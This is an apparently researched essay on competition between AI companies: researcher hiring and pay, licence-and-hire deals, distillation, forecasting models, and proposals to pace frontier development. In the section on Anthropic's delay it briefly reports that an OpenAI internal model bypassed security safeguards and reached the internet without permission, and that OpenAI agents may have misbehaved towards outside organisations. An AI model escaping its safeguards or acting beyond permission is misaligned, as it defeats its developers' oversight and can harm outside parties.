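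AI companies don't publish counts of their researchers, so data firms estimate them from public profiles. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

| Company | Annual growth in these staff | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 (summer 2026) |
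| Meta | – | 3 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) |

In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Two of its best-known researchers left within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

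All four companies hired more people than they lost. Moves between them, such as from DeepMind to Anthropic, cancel out in the group's total, so the group must have drawn staff from elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* reports that nearly a fifth of new staff at AI laboratories came from large technology companies, including Google's non-AI divisions, Amazon and Apple.

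Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to People in AI data cited in 宁明亮's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026). Zeki's figures for Meta differ, but they also include engineers, so Meta may have been adding engineers while only replacing its scientists.

People in AI puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years. Fast hiring could explain this short tenure, since the research staff grew by about 150% in a year. At that rate, half of a team would have joined within the past nine months even if nobody had left. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, the highest rate among the laboratories it compared.

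### Why companies pay so much

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best long-run figures on pay, based on publications linked to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The top 1% in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Over the same period, pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

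Later figures are much higher but come mostly from news reports. In 2025 Meta offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that included $1.5 billion in bonuses, then joined Meta a few months later. Reports that Meta paid $100 million signing bonuses were probably wrong. A Meta executive said the figure was some recruits' total pay, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

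These sums are small compared with the cost of data centres. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year, about 0.05% of the upper end of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. If a researcher makes a large training run even 1% more efficient, the saving could cover much of that cost.

宁明亮 argues that companies also pay to keep people away from competitors. If a researcher would add $30 million to a company's profits but cost it $20 million by joining a rival, the company should be willing to pay up to $50 million. The extra $20 million would buy no additional research, so part of the rise in pay may reflect only rivalry.

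### Microsoft's recruits, Google's contracts and xAI's founders

By the summer of 2025 Microsoft had hired at least 24 people from DeepMind, according to Verdict. They included Amar Subramanya, who had led engineering for the Gemini chatbot. That November Microsoft set up its Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, with recruits from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft had previously agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025).

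In 2026 at least ten people moved to Microsoft from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. GeekWire found that they included the core of the team behind OLMo, a model that Ai2 releases with its training data and code. Microsoft has not released its frontier models this way, so the move probably reduced what everyone else could learn from these researchers. Some might have left anyway, since Ai2's board chair had said that a nonprofit could hardly afford research at that scale.

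It is less clear that Microsoft's hiring brings AGI closer. Ali Farhadi, the former Ai2 chief who now runs the Superintelligence team, told Foley that he didn't understand what AGI means, and he stressed cost and specialised models. In November 2026 Microsoft moved a research laboratory, AI Frontiers, into its AI division. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), the researcher said the division favoured making models larger over the research he wanted to do. Microsoft Research said the laboratory's work would continue.

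Google has tried to slow departures from DeepMind with non-compete agreements, which temporarily bar people who leave from working for a rival. California bans such agreements, but British courts enforce reasonable ones, and DeepMind is based in London. According to TechSpot, people working on Gemini often faced six-month restrictions and senior researchers a full year, and some received full pay to do nothing. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had joined Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff asked him every week how to escape these contracts. Microsoft stood to gain if they were released. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reported that Google called its terms standard for the market.

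Making researchers wait before they join a competitor takes some of them out of research altogether during that time, but probably not many. DeepMind kept 78% of its staff for two years, which implies that about 12% left each year. If all of them sat out six months, the lost time would equal a year's work by about 6% of DeepMind's staff. The actual loss must be smaller, because many of those who left worked in the United States or didn't join a competitor.

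xAI shows how a new competitor can take people from its rivals and later return them. Its founders included researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to The Decoder (2026). By March 28, 2026, all eleven whom Musk had recruited had left, as The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported. One of the last two, Manuel Kroiss, had led pretraining. The other, Ross Nordeen, went to Anthropic, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Musk had by then said he was rebuilding the company from the ground up, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported.

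xAI added much less research talent to the industry than its list of founders suggests, because many of them were already doing frontier research elsewhere.

### Licensing a start-up's technology to hire its staff

Large companies have also hired whole teams. In a licence-and-hire deal, a company pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up.

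In March 2024, nearly all seventy employees of Inflection AI, which Suleyman had co-founded, resigned to join Microsoft, and Microsoft paid the remaining company $650 million (Fridman, 2026). According to the American Action Forum, $620 million of this was for a licence and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors and changed direction under new leaders. Since Microsoft was still bound by an agreement not to pursue AGI, the deal may at first have taken people away from frontier development.

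Google made a similar deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI that August. It paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence, according to Consilium Law, and rehired Shazeer, a co-founder and the person it wanted most. Shazeer left for OpenAI after 22 months, though Google can keep the licence.

In July 2025 Google licensed technology from Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its staff without taking a stake, according to Asianet Newsable. Reuters put the price at $2.4 billion. OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion had collapsed. Google gained a team that might otherwise have gone to a direct competitor, and the remaining employees soon joined another start-up.

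These deals concentrate people at companies with more compute, which may help them work faster. They also remove independent teams that might have tried something different. The law firm Torys (2026) notes that the start-ups left behind are often too depleted to compete. However, a lucrative deal may encourage other researchers to found companies and investors to back them, so over time these deals could increase the number of independent projects.

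In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The staff found that such partnerships give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others may not have. They also warned that the partnerships could affect access to compute and engineers, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025).

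The report reached no finding on the deals with Inflection, Character.AI or Windsurf. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Two months later the agency's top antitrust official said such deals appeared designed solely for that purpose, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

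### What a job move adds

Even when bidding only moves researchers between companies, it can raise total output if the new employer has more compute per researcher. Suppose a company's research output is the square root of the product of its researchers and its compute. Two companies have 100 researchers each, one with 100 units of compute and the other with 400, so their outputs are 100 and 200. If 60 researchers move to the company with more compute, the outputs become 63 and 253, and the total rises from 300 to 316.

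Total output rises by only 5%, and no other division of the same people would raise it more. But the larger company's output rises by 26%, so a hiring war can bring forward a milestone that one company has to reach alone. Such moves also interrupt work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research depends on teams that stay together, and that companies pay repeatedly to recruit the same few people.

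High pay can also increase the number of researchers, but this takes time. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 7,500 AI researchers in American industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. Better pay probably contributed, but the field's technical successes also attracted people. Foreign-born researchers account for more than half of the increase, and some of them would have done AI research elsewhere.

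Companies also hire AI researchers from universities. The share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% between the 2010s and the early 2020s. DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 professors from American universities in recent years, according to a count by The Atlantic cited in 钟钧渤's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026). These hires add to frontier research now but leave fewer people to train the next generation of researchers. A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2025 because of Meta's offers that year would finish in 2030, too late to help build AGI if it arrives before then. Engineers and physicists who retrain can contribute sooner.

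A recruit's most valuable contribution may be knowledge of what failed. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes Chinese companies competing for "recipes", meaning choices about a model's size, data mix and training. A wrong choice can waste tens of millions of yuan of compute. Zhou Chang, for example, moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make progress on models that handle images and video. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews, so a company can also learn from people it doesn't hire.

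Studies of non-compete law give a rough idea of how much movement between companies affects innovation. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes in these laws across American states between 1991 and 2014. After an average-sized increase in enforceability, patenting in a state fell by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. Publicly traded companies invested more, perhaps because they worried less about losing staff, but innovated less.

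If AI methods responded in the same proportion, progress that takes ten years under stricter contracts would take 8.1 to 8.4 years under looser ones. This is a generous estimate of mobility's contribution to frontier AI. Patents measure progress poorly, and the figure includes the effect of new companies as well as shared know-how. It is also a poor guide to any further gain, because most frontier companies are in California and already benefit from free movement.

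Two older studies suggest which moves matter most. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors changed jobs less after Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, especially those with narrow specialities. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who left American chip companies for foreign ones, and found that knowledge spread more readily when the recruit's expertise was very different from the new employer's. Microsoft should therefore learn more from hiring a DeepMind specialist than Anthropic or OpenAI would from hiring each other's researchers.

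But competition is only partly responsible for this exchange of ideas. If DeepMind and Anthropic were one company, their researchers could share what they knew without changing jobs. Researchers who move between companies undo some of the separation that competition creates, and their moves add to the pace of development only if they also learn from work that a single large company would never have tried.

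### Less published research

Akcigit and colleagues found that, compared with researchers who changed jobs within universities, those who left for companies wrote 64% fewer papers three years after the move and had over six times as many patents. By 2019 companies employed 68% of AI researchers in the United States but produced only about a third of AI papers.

These figures cover moves made by 2018, before the current race, so they mostly reflect the difference between universities and companies. Frontier companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training compute and methods, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also found it harder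 to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers revised their questions between the two editions, which may account for part of the drop. Nobody has a good count of the important methods companies leave unpublished.

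Secrecy can also drive researchers to competitors. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's loss of researchers coincided with its tighter publication rules. People left for several reasons, including the prospect of valuable shares at Anthropic and OpenAI. But when a researcher leaves because the company blocked a paper, the ideas may reach a competitor without being published.

### Training on a rival's answers

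Companies can also learn from a model they can't inspect. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs a capable base model, but saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax made most of the exchanges and redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

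This is attractive because it would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs. As a rough estimate, if each answer contained 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), 16 million answers would come to 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $800,000.

Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps anyone pass the leader, because a model trained only to imitate another's answers will struggle to surpass it. Developers can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the most useful material. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

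### How far followers are behind

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The leading American companies are closer together. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed GPT-6 Astra, which had shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index about ten weeks earlier.

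These gaps are between public models, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best models private. They also understate the lead when a follower builds models to do well on popular tests.

The gap between the leader and its nearest follower matters most when the leader stops. Suppose a leader would reach AGI in 36 months but halts, and its nearest follower is seven months behind. If the follower can match the leader's speed without anyone to copy, AGI comes seven months later. If the follower moves at only 70% of that speed once it has caught up, it needs 7 + 36/0.7, or about 58 months, and the delay is 22 months. The length of the gap alone therefore doesn't show how much one company's restraint would delay AGI.

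### Does racing ahead speed up rivals?

Arbel and Tokson argue that a country that races ahead in AI also helps its competitors advance, because they can copy what it finds. Their best example is the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to take the lead. Publication almost certainly sped up frontier development as well as helping a rival, because OpenAI went on to build things that Google had not.

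Their other main example is weaker. They note that DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, and argue that competitors learned from o1 that reasoning models were worth pursuing. But DeepSeek had already published the training algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, and previewed its own reasoning model only ten weeks after o1. OpenAI's success may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more effort into an approach it was already developing, but DeepSeek can't have learned the method from o1.

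Ideas also move from followers to leaders. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta assembled teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after the release of R1. A method that a small developer invents to save compute may be worth more to a company with ten times as many chips.

The opposing claim is that rivals keep secrets and so repeat one another's work. Secrecy can cause delay as well as duplication. To consider the delay alone, suppose that three companies each discover one useful idea a month, all different, and each idea stays secret for six months. After the first six months, every company learns of three new ideas a month, just as it would if they all published immediately. Secrecy delays each company by at most six months, and the delay doesn't grow.

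Progress slows further if companies waste time rediscovering ideas their rivals are still hiding. If a quarter of their discoveries are repeats, the three companies together find 2.25 new ideas a month instead of three, and work that would have taken 36 months takes 48. Unlike the six-month delay, this delay gets longer the further away the goal is.

Short gaps between companies can't show which effect is larger, because a rival that matches a new capability within months may have learned the method from a recruit or a paper, or may have spent money rediscovering it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 look more like parallel discovery than copying, and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 also seems to have partly repeated existing work. Both claims can therefore hold, since a leader's success helps followers choose what to work on, while secrecy makes them spend money working out the details.

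The balance depends on what a company would do without rivals. A monopolist wouldn't need to repeat work it had already done, but it might publish even less. Gan's result that publishing every finding would remove the incentive to race applies only if companies publish their findings, and the leading companies are publishing less and less.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents that carry out research may first make leading researchers more valuable and later make them less so. Suppose a project takes 90 hours of human work to write code and run experiments, and 10 hours to decide what to try. If agents take over the 90 hours, one researcher can direct ten projects in the 100 hours that one project used to take. Good judgement then becomes much more valuable, as long as there is enough compute for ten projects.

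Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) found that companies were automating more of their research while placing extraordinary value on the few people who can direct it. In July OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Some researchers told Axios they thought the time in which their skills would command such pay was running out. If agents also become better at choosing experiments, companies will have more reason to spend their money on chips instead of researchers.

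Know-how would also spread differently. An AI agent can't resign and join a competitor, and a company can run thousands of copies without paying them to stay. What the agents learn would remain in code, records and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rivals would have to steal these, copy the agent's behavior through distillation, or find the same results with their own agents. If one company kept its best research agent private, its lead could grow for longer than today's few months before outsiders noticed.

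## Forecasting models and how much time rivalry might save

Forecasters estimate when AI will reach a milestone by projecting compute, research labour and improvements in method. They usually take recent trends as given, which already include whatever rivalry has added, so their forecasts estimate the date with rivalry. To estimate the date without it, they would have to assume how much more slowly the inputs would have grown and run the model again.

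### From effective compute to a date

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied several of Gan's assumptions, maintains one of the most detailed forecasting models. The model has three stages. In the first, companies build up effective compute until AI can take over coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the judgement to choose experiments worth running. In the third, each generation of AI systems helps build a better successor sooner.

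The first stage ends with what *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls an Automated Coder. At that point the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters have tried three methods of estimating how much effective compute this will take.

The original method used time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR defines the length of each of 228 software tasks as the time a professional engineer needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. GPT-4's was four minutes. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and forecasters disagree about how quickly horizons will lengthen as effective compute grows.

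Lifland and his co-authors now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend that trend. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue.

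Researchers and experiments together determine how fast methods improve. AI that does some of the researchers' work adds to the supply of research labour, so progress speeds up as AI improves. Small differences in the assumed strength of this feedback can change the forecast date substantially.

### The November 2026 forecast

In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. A speed-up of this size is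 also a bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on chips as well as people.

They then forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, defined as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
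| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All six authors think this researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is the milestone closest to AGI. Several of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

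Other forecasters have brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Forecasts like these change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. If rivalry brings AGI forward by a few months, nobody could detect the effect by comparing AGI's actual arrival date with an earlier forecast. Comparing two runs of the same model is more useful, because many of the model's errors shift both dates in the same direction.

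### What slower compute growth would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how much longer AI would take to master long tasks if companies couldn't keep increasing their compute at the rate of 2019–2025.

Their model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, so that

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency).

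In the second, companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while this gives

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to it, so halving one halves the other. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, each doubling of compute eventually lengthens the time horizon by about 85%.

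Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the equation predicts, though it levelled off a little for the largest models. They did not consider this decisive, since the test covered only two families.

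The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI has more progress left to make when the slowdown begins.

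The delays could be even longer if the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues made that assumption, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

These results suggest that rivalry could save years if it kept investment growing when companies would otherwise have slowed it. But the model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so automating research can't set off an acceleration on its own. The November forecast depends on that kind of acceleration. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a slowdown in compute growth that begins in 2028 would come too late to matter.

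Time horizons have also grown faster in recent years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR figures showing that they doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. Unless compute growth also sped up by about half, something besides compute contributed to the acceleration. The same paper attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms, with a plausible range of 31% to 71%, and the rest to compute.

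### A milestone that needs 1,000 times more

A simple example shows how rivalry's effects on compute and on ideas combine. Suppose that a milestone needs 1,000 times the effective compute available today. If compute grows c-fold a year and algorithmic progress makes it a times as effective each year, the wait in years is

log(1,000) ÷ log(c × a).

Suppose also that compute would grow 3-fold a year without rivalry and grows 4-fold with it. The 4-fold rate is close to the historical growth of training compute, which Epoch AI has put at 4 to 5 times a year, but nobody has measured what that growth would have been without rivalry.

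| Algorithmic progress a year | Wait without rivalry | Wait with rivalry | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 15.7 months |
| 3-fold in both cases | 3.14 years | 2.78 years | 4.4 months |
| 3-fold without rivalry, 2.5-fold with it | 3.14 years | 3.00 years | 1.7 months |
| 3-fold without rivalry, 4-fold with it | 3.14 years | 2.49 years | 7.8 months |
| 10-fold in both cases | 2.03 years | 1.87 years | 1.9 months |

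With no algorithmic progress, rivalry saves well over a year. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the saving falls to just over four months. Better algorithms shorten the wait with or without rivalry, so faster compute growth has less time to make a difference.

In the third row, companies keep secrets from one another and duplicate work, which cuts algorithmic progress to 2.5-fold and removes more than half of the remaining gain. If algorithmic progress fell below 2.25-fold, rivalry would delay the milestone, because 4 × 2.25 equals the 3 × 3 in the case without rivalry.

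The fourth row assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues' model does, that more compute also allows more experiments and so leads to better algorithms, which nearly doubles the time saved. In this example, whether rivalry saves two months or eight therefore depends on whether the industry learns more from the extra experiments than it loses to secrecy and duplicated work.

In the last row, AI agents have made algorithmic progress much faster, and the extra compute saves less than two months. This estimate assumes that the agents would be just as productive with fewer chips. If they need compute to run and to test their ideas, the extra spending caused by rivalry would save more time.

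Rivalry saves more time when the milestone is further away. With 3-fold algorithmic progress, it saves about two months if the milestone requires 30 times today's effective compute and almost nine if it requires a million times. These figures leave out any time rivalry has already saved, because the calculation starts today. If compute had grown 3-fold instead of 4-fold in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared, companies would now have about a third as much. They would need another six months to make up the difference, which would raise the total saving to between ten and eleven months.

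The result also depends on what would happen without the rivalry. If xAI's absence lowered compute growth only from 4-fold to 3.8-fold a year, its presence would save about three weeks. A merger could be faster than rivalry. If three equal companies pooled their compute today, they would need only 333 times more. With compute and methods each improving 3-fold a year, they would get there in 2.64 years, about seven weeks sooner than three rivals whose compute grows 4-fold. In practice, a merged company couldn't easily combine all its data centres for one training run, and because supply is limited, rivals' extra spending buys less compute at first than these growth rates imply.

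Surveys of AI researchers could help narrow the range. Respondents could say when they expect a given milestone, and then when they would expect it if the leading companies merged or followed a common limit on speed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition by AI company employees, doesn't provide these estimates. It included no question about how many months competitive pressure saves, and people who disagreed with it had no reason to sign.

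### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

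Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models at the same time, so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

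A day after Anthropic's announcement, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this postponement.

Much of the explanation is that Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. It can still run experiments, train smaller models and improve existing ones, using some of the chips that the large run would have occupied. The postponed run can then use what the researchers learn in the meantime. If methods improve 3-fold a year, six weeks of research makes the run about 14% more efficient.

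Competitors limit the effect further, because even a complete six-week halt by Anthropic would delay frontier progress at most until the next company caught up.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up even six weeks of work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement can't settle this, but records of how Anthropic divided its compute before and after November could.

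The delay of two to three days applied to one kind of work at one company while the rest of its research continued, so it doesn't measure what would happen if every company slowed down. Multiplying it by six companies would also mislead, because a common limit could restrict the research itself and would leave no competitor within the group to take over the lead. Anthropic chose a delay it could accept with OpenAI and Google close behind, and it might have chosen a much longer one without them, so the small number doesn't show that rivalry has little effect on the pace.

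Amodei hopes that a leading company can spread good safety practices, because others copy them to attract staff and customers. But he concedes that his company pushes its rivals and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Proposals for a common pace

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. But Leicht objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Proposals for pacing differ in what they limit and how much time they would gain.

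Amodei's November essay recommends a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, though they could keep using older models in the meantime. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new model, so each generation of AI researchers starts work late. It is much shorter than all the waits added together because the older model is only slightly worse. Amodei had suggested that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risks, but Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposal would not provide that much extra time.

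*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute, with the rest going mainly to serving customers and safety work. Each company would disclose how it uses its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

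A one-year delay seems plausible from simple arithmetic. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research before the cap, so the cap cuts that research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the second row of the earlier table, making up that loss takes seven months. Fewer experiments would also slow algorithmic progress, adding to the delay.

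| Common rule | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| International agreement in *AI 2040* | Superintelligence in 2040 |

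The first two rows are Lifland's estimates, which assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The last row is a target, not a model's result. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 through slower research, more openness and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Gan's common rule, which extends the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months, falls between the cap and this plan.

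The numbers in the first three rows all come from one group's models or members, so an error in how the group treats AI-driven research could affect all of them. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the members, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), considered compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap works immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, once AI does more of the research.

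Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested stricter versions in *How to pace the US frontier*. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Other options included a temporary halt to all improvements and a legal limit on the risk that each company creates.

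These delays equal the time that rivalry saves only if companies without rivals would have adopted the same rules. A monopolist might never limit itself to 15% if it thought AI was safe, or might wait much longer than a year if it feared a catastrophe. The cap is therefore a better guide to what companies could achieve by agreeing on a pace than to how fast a single company would choose to go.

A slower pace might also lose less time than these estimates suggest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them. If a company saves three months by hurrying but then loses two to an accident, it gains only one month overall.

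### Would Chinese developers close the gap?

The usual objection to an American limit is that Chinese companies would catch up and then set the pace. Amodei gives this as a reason to reject a full pause, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt that covered only American companies could therefore stop the frontier from advancing for perhaps a year, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers moved more slowly without new American models to follow.

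Lifland agrees that the lead is short but concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China, because in his view making superintelligence safe needs many years, more than any American lead can provide. His group would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious. If China refused and raced ahead, the group would have American companies resume at the slowest speed that kept them in front.

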